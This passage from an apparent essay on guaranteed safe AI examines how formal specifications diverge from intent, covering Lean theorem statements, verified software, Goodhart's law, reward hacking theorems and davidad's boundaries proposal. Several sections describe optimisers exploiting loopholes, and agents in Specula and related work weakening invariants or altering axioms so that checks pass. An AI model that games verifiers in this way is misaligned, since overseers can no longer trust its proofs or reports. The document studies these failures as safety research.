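The requirements treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, including a command to crash. Cofer and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military aircraft. That is reasonable when a trained person gives the orders, but it means that φ mostly specified who could command the aircraft and left open which commands were good. Someone who stole an authorised user's identity could do a lot of damage without violating φ. The last phase added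 a limit on where the aircraft could go, which held even with malicious software on board.

### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics should be an easier case, because a theorem doesn't depend on a model of the world that could be wrong, and mathematicians mostly agree on what their statements mean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean, a widely used program for writing and checking such proofs, keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. It can't check whether the statement is the one the mathematician meant.

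Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for people who hear that phrase and wonder what it means, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n:\quad \text{if } n \ge 3, \text{ then } a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts it as a statement because it is well formed, but would reject any attempted proof.

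If someone asked an AI to prove or refute this statement, the AI could answer with $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$, and Lean would accept the refutation because every step would be correct. Someone who read only the statement's label, "FermatsLastTheorem", might then believe that a computer had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

A less dramatic mismatch occurred in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture. Xena calls the corollary an impressive result in itself. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

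Nobody had made a mistake in logic here, and OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems. But a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the headline result" would be wrong. Lean's checks are still valuable. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

An expert can usually compare a Lean statement with the ordinary one quickly, but some statements rely on thousands of lines of definitions. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Lean's standard, human-checked library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions needed to state the theorem are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic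 groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

Xena's best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. This is an exception to premise 3 of the critics' argument, which holds that a proof has no bearing on whether φ matches intent. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition had replaced one of the groups with another, the real one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof could exist. The proof therefore rules out many mistakes, but not a definition so loose that it let extra groups onto the list, because that would make the statement weaker and easier to prove.

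The same difference matters for safety, because trying to prove that a system satisfies φ will reveal a mistake that makes φ impossible to satisfy, but won't reveal an omission.

The tools are a smaller worry in mathematics, but not a negligible one. Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a checker accept a false statement. Checking a very large proof also takes equipment that few people have. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the writer at Xena ran out of memory trying to compile it. It compiled on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

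### The proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic and a company called Theorem avoided most of the work of writing specifications for the no-crash proofs they published in October 2026. The 123 libraries were already part of Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs small test programs on vast numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team automatically turned these tests into formal specifications that cover every input below the size limit.

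Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. The seL4 proof alone had taken about 11 person-years. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues advised against trying to verify existing code because it is harder than developing the code and the proof together, but AI has made that advice look dated.

The specifications require only that the 239 test programs exit normally, so they don't cover functions that no test calls. They also don't require the right answer, except where a test includes an assertion about it. A program that reads documents could misread every one and still meet its specification, and so could a program that exits immediately whatever the input. One proof in the project went further. Claude proved that the compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format, so that specification does cover what the code is for.

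Even this limited specification was worth proving. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the earlier testing had missed. One of them let a crafted input overflow a buffer in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured documents.

### The strong version and open-ended AI

The strong version of the critics' argument fails if proofs remove a real risk without making people careless about other risks. The risk was plainly real for ordinary software, since unverified compilers, helicopters and well-tested libraries all failed specifications that their makers would have endorsed. None of these studies measured whether proofs made people careless, though CompCert's developer responded to testing by proving more, and DARPA paid people to attack its verified aircraft.

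The questions that remained were also smaller. In the distributed systems, the bugs were in code and specifications that typically came to a few hundred lines, and tests that Fonseca and colleagues aimed at those lines could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The weak version holds up well, since proofs left real questions about $m$ and φ in every case, but the strong version is wrong about this kind of software.

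It could still be right about AI that acts freely in the world. A server's surroundings are easy to test because a researcher can duplicate a packet as often as necessary, but nobody can do the same with an economy or an election. HACMS could also leave the choice of commands to an authorised person. An AI agent would make many of those choices itself, so φ would have to cover what HACMS deliberately left open in the aircraft's requirements.

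Verified software also benefits from programmers who want more than φ requires. IronFleet's servers removed duplicate requests because their programmers knew what people use such servers for, and the libraries in OSS-Fuzz do useful work because people wrote them to do it. In both cases φ omitted something important, but little harm resulted. An AI system selected only for passing verification would not have this protection. If removing duplicates made IronFleet slower, a search for the fastest program that satisfied φ would delete the seven lines that remove them.

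## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect specification

IronFleet's programmers wanted a useful server and considered only a few designs. A search algorithm tries any design it can reach, including ones no person would have thought of. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions a 2002 experiment in which artificial evolution was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The evolved circuit instead picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers, something nobody would think to tell a human engineer not to do.

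### A search through a million plans

Suppose an AI can choose among a million plans, all of which provably meet φ. Of these, 1,000 violate intent and the other 999,000 are sound. The AI also has a task score for how well each plan does the job. The sound plans' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The violating plans' scores have the same spread but a mean of 3.

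The best sound plan will score about 4.9 on average, and the best violating plan about 6.2. If the AI picks the plan with the highest score, it will pick a violating one about 999 times in 1,000, whereas a random choice would do so only once in 1,000.

A weaker search does less damage. If the AI draws some of the plans at random and takes the best of those, the risk depends on how many it draws:

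| Plans compared | Chance that the best one violates intent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The specification and the proof are the same in every row. People who tested the system with a small search budget would probably see nothing wrong, and could then confidently give it a larger one. Making violations rarer helps less than one might expect. Even if only one plan in the million violated intent, it would rank first about 3.5 per cent of the time.

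The example depends on two assumptions. One is that violating plans tend to score higher than other plans. If both kinds had the same distribution of scores, searching harder would not increase the risk. But the assumption is often reasonable, because many of the things people want from a system take time or money, and skipping them frees up resources that can be used to raise the score.

The other assumption is that scores follow a bell curve, which makes very high scores extremely rare among sound plans. If the scores followed exponential distributions with the same means and standard deviations, high scores would be more common in both groups, and the top plan would violate intent only about 2 per cent of the time. So a strong search through an imperfect φ can be fatal, but isn't always. The result depends on how scores are distributed at the extremes, which is usually what people know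 least about.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a measure can make it stop tracking the goal it stood for.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus a random error, the cases that score highest will tend to have a large error as well as a large amount of the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant think this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

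The harm from strong optimisation depends on the errors in the specification. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also allows the error to depend on the goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, raising the measure still raises the goal without limit. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and an independent error has a variance of 1, each extra point on the measure raises the goal by about 0.8 points.

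Heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are not especially rare, can be much worse. In a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed, large errors tend to occur with small amounts of the goal, and optimising the measure drives the goal towards zero, its lowest possible value. They point out that in practice people can observe neither the goal nor the error, so it may be hard to tell which case applies.

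Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds in the ordinary range but fails outside it. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so a rule that links measured wind speed to damage will fail in the worst storms. According to *Embedded Agency*, typical plans avoid this problem, but optimising too hard leads away from them. The million plans follow this pattern, because violators are a negligible share of the average plans but make up most of the best ones.

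In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a possible example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a system that learns to score answers may reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. A world model offers some protection if $m$ correctly predicts what happens when the AI acts and φ is about the outcome people care about, because the proof then accounts for the effects of the AI's actions. This doesn't help if φ itself is about length.

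Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described this effect as unlikely in its experiments because the language models of 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate the measure, but it warned that later systems might be.

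### What happens to the things a specification omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied objectives that leave out some of what people care about. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and are better off when any of them increases, but physical limits prevent the attributes from all increasing forever. A robot receives an objective that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and keeps improving the world by that standard.

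Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. This would increase its score, so the state would not be final.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and can't fall below 0, so overall utility starts at 20. If the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to 0. Its objective rises from 10 to about 14, while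 overall utility falls from 20 to about 14.

The loss in this version is limited because nothing can fall below zero. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising the incomplete objective then eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, no matter which attributes they choose to include.

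The proof applies only if the robot gains something by reducing what its objective omits. A warehouse robot saves no time or electricity by spoiling the view from the window, so the proof gives no reason to think it would. The omissions to worry about are things that use the same resources as the task.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems are about objectives, while φ is a limit on what a system may do. But the same reasoning applies to a system that maximises a task score subject to φ. Suppose the recommender maximises revenue, and φ requires community well-being to be at least 3. Any well-being above 3 uses up attention that could bring in revenue, so well-being will fall to exactly 3, even if the people who chose 3 meant it as a bare minimum and expected most systems to do better. Diversity, which φ doesn't constrain, will fall to its minimum.

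Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for remedies, and found that if the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on its objective is a real gain. They admit this is hard to arrange, since the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown.

The alternative is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this fails too, because the robot could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before anyone intervened, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Regular revision works if the robot never lowers any attribute unnecessarily, people keep naming the attributes that currently matter most at the margin, and the world changes slowly enough for them to keep up. For guaranteed safe AI, this would mean revising the specification φ and producing a new proof before the system had optimised very far under the old one.

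### When a stand-in is safe to optimise

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed that an objective leaves something out and worked out the consequences. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any simplified objective is safe. They call a true reward function and a stand-in for it "hackable" if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

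where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the total rewards the policies can expect under the two functions. If no such pair exists, making the system better by the stand-in can never make it worse in truth.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it omits the kitchen. In this case, omissions are tolerable as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single included room.

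This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom gives the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, but the owner, who also values the kitchen, would give them 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. Suppose a set of policies contains some policy and everything sufficiently similar to it, as the set of all policies does. Two reward functions are then unhackable on that set only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them assigns every policy the same value. This still holds when the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. They concluded that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader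 values.

If the list of policies is finite, there is nearly always an unhackable stand-in reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a technical condition missing from the original theorem. But the stand-in may not be much simpler than the true reward. In a tiny world with four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a simplified reward could treat only one pair of policies at a time as equally good.

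They also think their definition may be too strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because it gives no credit for solving climate change, but this doesn't matter in practice for a dishwashing robot. "Hackable" means that the stand-in reward can rise while the true reward falls, not that a learning system will find a way to make this happen. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, which they cite, optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. In some of these, the true reward rose with the stand-in for a while and then suddenly collapsed.

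*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes a more lenient definition to Laidlaw and colleagues. It takes a stand-in that correlates with the true objective under some reference policy, and counts it as hackable only if fully optimising it gives a worse result than the reference policy. The example of the million plans would clearly fail even this test if violations did serious harm, since a plan picked at random would be better than the winner.

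An optimiser can exploit errors in the world model in the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that if the model and the real world give different rankings of policies, and neither ranking is a complete tie, then some policy looks better than another in the model but is worse in reality. This holds for the same large sets of policies as Skalse and colleagues' theorem. Limiting the choice to a finite list of policies does not guarantee protection.

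The paper also shows how far ahead a system can safely plan. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what follows any action, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. The model and the world will never disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions about a pair of policies if the planning horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

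$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the most that a single step can earn, a model whose error is at most one in a hundred allows a horizon of 11 steps. Reducing the error to one in ten thousand raises the horizon only to 101. $\delta$ must be the model's worst error rather than its average error in ordinary use, because a planner can steer towards whatever situation the model gets most wrong. For the same reason, the error rate in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for discounting a proof should also be a worst case.

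### A specification that can be fully satisfied

Joar Skalse was joint first author of both the paper on reward hacking and the paper that introduced guaranteed safe AI, and the second cites the first as a reason to expect a gap between what people specify and what they intend. So the proposal's advocates know these results well. Part of their reply is the ceiling on φ, which allows optimisation pressure to end once a system fully satisfies φ.

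This works if meeting φ is all the system is trying to do. An AI that searched the million plans and stopped at the first one that met φ would violate intent one time in a thousand, and more computing power would not change that. But people build AI systems to do things, and the easiest way to satisfy a safety specification is often to do nothing. Once the AI maximises a task score subject to φ, the optimisation pressure returns, and φ only limits which plans the AI can choose.

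Skalse and colleagues' theorem also applies to the policies that pass verification. Suppose φ requires the chance of an injury to be below one in ten thousand. If a policy meets this requirement with room to spare, every sufficiently similar policy meets it too. The theorem then implies that the task score and people's real preferences will rank some pair of these policies in opposite orders, unless the two rankings are identical or one of them ranks all the policies equally. Verification can exclude the policies that φ forbids, but it can't make the task score safe to maximise among the rest.

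An obvious repair is to ask for a plan that is good enough rather than the best one, and to choose at random among those that qualify. How well this works depends on the threshold. If any score above 0 qualifies, about 0.2 per cent of the qualifying plans violate intent. The share rises to 3.6 per cent at a threshold of 2 and 83 per cent at 4. An owner who competes with others will be tempted to raise the threshold.

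A related method, quantilising, chooses at random from the best few per cent of the options. Skalse and colleagues list it among the alternatives to maximising a reward. The top 1 per cent of the million plans contains 10,000 plans. Since only 1,000 plans violate intent, the risk of choosing one can't exceed 10 per cent, however the scores are distributed. This guarantee is useful because nobody has to know what the violations are. But it depends on violations being rare among all the plans, and the method will usually miss the very best plans, including the sound ones.

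Optimisation pressure can also act before the system has satisfied φ. Suppose an AI generates programs until one passes the verifier. One attempt in 10,000 satisfies φ in the way people intended, and one in 1,000 satisfies it through a loophole, such as returning an empty list. The AI stops as soon as it has satisfied φ, as the reply recommends, but the program it stops at will use the loophole about ten times out of eleven.

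The reply therefore removes one source of pressure but leaves two others, the task score and the difficulty of meeting φ in the intended way. It is strongest for a system with a modest task and a φ that ordinary solutions easily meet. A powerful AI used for hard problems is unlikely to fit that description.

### Image classifiers with correct proofs

An image classifier from 2019 gives a measured example of a correct proof whose specification did not match what people see. It recognised handwritten digits. Such classifiers can fail when someone changes an image so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, and researchers wanted a guarantee against this. Their specification requires the classifier to give the correct label $y$ of an image $x$ to every altered image $x'$ in which no pixel has changed by more than $\varepsilon$:

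$$\text{if } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \text{ then } f(x') = y.$$

Zhang and colleagues proved that their classifier met this requirement for 87 per cent of the test images, with $\varepsilon$ set at 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

The specification assumes that changes of this size never turn one digit into another. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for counterexamples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar image of a different digit and used it to alter the original within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered images.

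The classifier gave 96 of the 100 automatically altered images their original label, roughly as expected from its proof, but it agreed with the people on only 63 per cent of these images. It agreed with them on 12 per cent of the images altered by hand, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Tramèr and colleagues note that the proof is mathematically correct.

Training for the specification had made matters worse for this classifier and others. When people saw an automatically altered image as a new digit, a classifier with no special protection agreed with them 51 per cent of the time, while one known for resisting changes of this size agreed 8 per cent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues think such resistant classifiers rely on features that survive large changes but predict the digit only in this collection of images. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fair guide there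 to whether a digit is an 8.

They also proved that, for this task, writing a specification that exactly matched human perception would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a measure of distance always put two images of the same digit closer together than two images of different digits, anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. The strong version of the critics' argument needs this further premise. A rougher specification with a smaller $\varepsilon$ is easy to write and more often right, although training for small changes also made classifiers somewhat worse on the altered images.

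This is an old result about a simple task, but later work has not removed the difficulty. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported no known method that made classifiers better at noticing changes that matter while keeping their resistance to changes that don't. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined a much smaller limit on the size of changes, the commonly used 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the brightness range. The changes that fooled the classifier also affected what people saw fairly often, so some of its supposed mistakes were reasonable.

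A more recent paper, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026), changes φ by replacing pixel distance with a scale along which the meaning of an image changes. It calculates the points where the classifier's label could switch and certifies the stretches in between. This is closer to what people care about, but someone still has to decide which changes of meaning to consider and where along the scale the label ought to switch.

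### Agents that can change the specification

AI agents now write formal specifications as well as programs, so an optimiser may be able to change the specification instead of satisfying it. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which coding agents write specifications for existing software. Each specification has a formal model of what the code does and a set of invariants, statements that must be true in every state the model can reach. Cheng and colleagues warn that an agent whose goal is to make the model match recorded runs of the code may weaken the invariants or manipulate the model just to get a match. They have found that this is often subtle and hard to catch.

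*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes the mathematical equivalent, in which an AI gets a proof accepted by altering the axioms or definitions. The proof is valid, but it proves the wrong statement, like the refutation of the mis-stated Fermat's Last Theorem, except that here the AI changed the statement.

Specula combines two checks that are hard to cheat at the same time. One requires the model to allow everything the real code did in the recorded runs. The other searches the model for states that break an invariant. A model loose enough to allow anything would pass the first check but fail the second by reaching forbidden states, while a model too restrictive to reach a forbidden state would probably fail to match the recorded runs. An agent could still pass both checks by loosening the model and weakening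 the invariants together, so Specula also requires the agent to cite a source for each invariant, such as a code comment or a bug report.

Cheng and colleagues used Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, all of which they reproduced in the real code. They reported 89 of the bugs, and developers have confirmed 68. Reproducing a bug proves that an agent didn't invent it, but it can't reveal bugs that Specula missed because an invariant was too weak.

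Sometimes a weaker invariant is the right one. Raft, a standard protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement, requires most servers to have an entry in durable storage before the system reports it as committed. Specula found from MongoDB's revision history that the database can report an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory, because its developers had decided to give up some durability for speed. Specula wrote a weaker invariant to match. An agent that weakened the invariant only to pass the check could have written the same formula.

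## The reply that safety needs only a partial specification

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI have one main reply to their critics, which is that φ only has to rule out disaster and can leave nearly everything else people want unspecified. MongoDB's developers made a similar choice on a far smaller scale when they gave up a guarantee they had decided they didn't need.

### What the specification has to imply

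Suppose a company wants a DNA synthesiser that can't make a dangerous virus. It could forbid every sequence on a list of known viruses, or allow only sequences that biologists have cleared. Both lists will have gaps. A gap in the list of viruses lets a virus through, while a gap in the list of cleared sequences only inconveniences a researcher by blocking something harmless.

The list of cleared sequences is a conservative specification, meaning that it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues include such specifications among the possible ways to write φ. The logic is

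$$\varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no catastrophe},$$

with no arrow back. φ may forbid a great deal of harmless behaviour, and it doesn't have to imply $W$ either. A synthesiser that meets it could still be slow, expensive and unreliable.

Advocates can therefore accept every premise of the critics' argument and still say that the critics hold the proof to the wrong standard. The last term in the earlier inequality was the chance that a system meets φ but people don't get $W$. Advocates care about the chance that a system meets φ and a catastrophe follows. Since $W$ rules out catastrophes, this second chance can't be larger than the first, and with a well-chosen φ it should be much smaller.

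The difficulty is that φ has to be both partial and conservative. It has to leave most things out so that people can write and inspect it, but it can't leave out anything that could lead to catastrophe. The list of known viruses is partial but not conservative, because it omits the unknown ones. φ can safely omit music and friendship only if no route to catastrophe involves them. So the people who write φ don't need a theory of the good life, but they do need to understand how catastrophes can happen, including through plans that no human would think of.

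### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank eight approaches to the safety specification by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by their general intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
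| 4 | A logical formula in which uninterpreted neural networks stand for some human concepts |
| 5 | A formal specification made of parts that AI wrote and people checked |
| 6 | Hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive safety properties, which take great effort to formalise |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The no-crash proofs and the verified aircraft belong at level 3. Level 7 is $W$ written out as mathematics, and the objection that nobody can formalise human values applies to that level. Advocates don't need level 7. For an AI that acts freely in the world, they need one of the levels just below it, where φ covers safety broadly but not everything else.

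That is still far above level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so φ would need a very detailed world model. The alternative is to require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box system.

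A broader specification isn't always harder to write, though. Engineers can state formally that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can state formally what it means to recognise one correctly in a camera image. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. If survival were similarly easy to define, a short φ might be enough.

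### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple, joint first author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, had already stated this hope as a hypothesis. He writes online as davidad. In December 2022, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, outlined a plan in which AI would help people build a world model that they could understand, and a verifier would check an AI's policy against that model before anyone deployed it. The aim was to get humanity through the period of greatest danger from AI, and one of the plan's assumptions is the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. ("Deontic" means having to do with duties and permissions.)

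The hypothesis concerns finite trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions in the world model. It claims that there is a set of features $f_1, \dots, f_k$, each of which gives every trajectory a number no higher than 0:

$$f_i : \text{finite trajectories} \to (-\infty, 0].$$

These features have to meet three conditions.

1. People can understand them.
2. People can be reasonably confident that if all the features are near 0, humanity very probably has existential safety, which means roughly that it neither dies out nor permanently loses its prospects.
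3. It is feasible, with technology that science puts within reach, to keep all the features at 0 with high probability.

Features that meet two of the conditions are easy to find. "Nobody ever dies" is clear and safe, but no technology can achieve it. A neural network that predicted disasters perfectly might meet the last two conditions, but people couldn't understand it. "This AI stays switched off" is clear and feasible, but it leaves humanity exposed to every other AI. As this last example shows, the hypothesis requires more than a harmless machine, because the features must also secure humanity's survival against other dangers.

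The second condition also contains an informal step, because people have to be "reasonably confident" that features near 0 mean safety, and no proof gives them that confidence. davidad accepts this and expects people to gain confidence by reviewing the formal text, much as programmers review code. He also thinks the best formal definitions may be surprisingly short. So premise 3 of the critics' argument still holds, but people would have fewer things to judge.

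In 2023, Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, explained the hypothesis with an analogy of his. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Written as a feature, with $L$ for the loudest sound in decibels, this is

$$f = \min(0,\; 80 - L).$$

A quiet concert scores 0, and one that reaches 95 decibels scores −15. Mozart and a vacuum cleaner get the same score if they are equally loud.

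The analogy works because sound damages ears mainly by being loud, and a cheap meter can measure loudness. The hypothesis needs a comparable quantity, or a few of them, for the survival of humanity, and nobody has yet shown that any exist.

davidad had a rough idea of where to look. He thought it quite plausible that some natural property $Q$ lies between two extremes:

$$\text{all principles that humanity's ideal volition would endorse} \;\Rightarrow\; Q \;\Rightarrow\; \text{don't kill everyone}.$$

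The left-hand end refers to "coherent extrapolated volition", what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. $Q$ lies strictly between the ends, so it requires less than the ideal and more than avoiding extinction. He calls the distance between the ends a vast moral gulf, which is a reason for optimism because it leaves a lot of room for $Q$.

The right-hand arrow makes $Q$ useful for safety. The left-hand arrow means that a world that met every ideal principle would also meet $Q$, so $Q$ would never rule out the ideal. The left-hand arrow isn't strictly necessary for the reply, because a conservative specification may forbid good things as well as bad ones.

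In the discussion below his post, davidad suggested that $Q$ might limit some of the most important bad things and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as access to enough resources for everyone to maintain at least their previous standard of living. The minimum would stop an optimiser from reducing those goods to nothing, but, as with the recommender's minimum for community well-being, people probably wouldn't get much more than the guaranteed amount.

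He also compared $Q$ to the law. Over the centuries people have drawn increasingly formal lines around things that count as definitely bad, and he thinks this has done a great deal to reduce them. The comparison makes $Q$ look slightly better than it is, because courts can interpret a law when somebody finds a loophole, and legislators can close it afterwards. A proof checker applies φ exactly as written, and after a large enough catastrophe nobody would be left to amend it.

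### Boundaries around people

Stabbing, poisoning and infecting someone all involve something from outside entering the person's body without permission. davidad's main candidate for $Q$ builds on this. If a formula could locate the boundaries around people in a world model and detect violations of them, φ wouldn't need a list of weapons and diseases.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch supplied the mathematics. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists a post from October 2022 in which he defined boundaries as directed Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of something from its surroundings. If $V$ is the state of the inside, $E$ the state of the environment and $B$ the state of the blanket, then

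$$P(V, E \mid B) = P(V \mid B)\,P(E \mid B).$$

Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the environment. For a person, the blanket would include the skin and the senses. Speech reaches a person by way of the senses, while a bullet goes straight through the blanket. The definition doesn't use any human concepts, such as bodies or murder, so it might work even in a world model that an AI wrote in unfamiliar terms.

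davidad never thought boundaries would be all of $Q$. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written dialogue from February 2024, he agreed that protecting them would cover much of safety but that φ would also have to specify clean water, clean air and a manageably small set of other things. He wanted boundaries to express rules against harming people, against disrespecting their autonomy and, if the idea went very well, against excluding them from cooperation. For the last of these, an AI would have to treat people as players in a shared game even if it could predict them well enough to treat them as part of the scenery.

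The proposal also gives up some benefits that most people would want from a powerful AI. Kolly and Segerie quote davidad as saying that his plan could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a cancer grows inside the Markov blanket and treating it would mean crossing the boundary. Similarly, in the dialogue, a patient wants a surgeon to cut out a tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries stops the surgeon.

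Ideal human principles would surely allow the operation, and probably encourage it. A $Q$ that forbids it therefore doesn't follow from those principles, so the left-hand arrow in the chain doesn't hold. The right-hand arrow can still hold, so $Q$ may still be safe. But this version of $Q$ is merely conservative, not the natural halfway point that davidad hoped for.

An exception for consent would let the surgeon operate. davidad hoped to get one from what Critch calls boundary protocols, but said he couldn't yet see how to fill in the mathematical details. Consent also brings back some of the difficulty boundaries were supposed to avoid. φ would have to distinguish a patient who agrees after a fair explanation from one talked into it by a very persuasive AI, and that distinction depends on much of what people value.

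A commenter on the dialogue raised other cases, asking when a baby gets a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia is always a violation, and how much of a toxin counts as crossing a line, given that people breathe out carbon dioxide and serve each other alcohol. The commenter guessed that such questions might not matter if the only aim was to preserve life. This seems right for the first two, since humanity can survive either answer. But the toxin question has to be answered with a numerical limit. An AI that gained anything by polluting the air would pollute it right up to that limit, so people's lives could depend on where the limit was.

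### Harm avoidance that favours extinction

Boundaries belong to a family of ideas on which a good agent above all avoids doing harm. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher D'Alessandro (2024) examines this family, focusing on AI that follows a deontological theory, one that judges acts by duties and permissions rather than mainly by their consequences. He argues that several respectable theories of this kind could lead a capable AI to favour human extinction.

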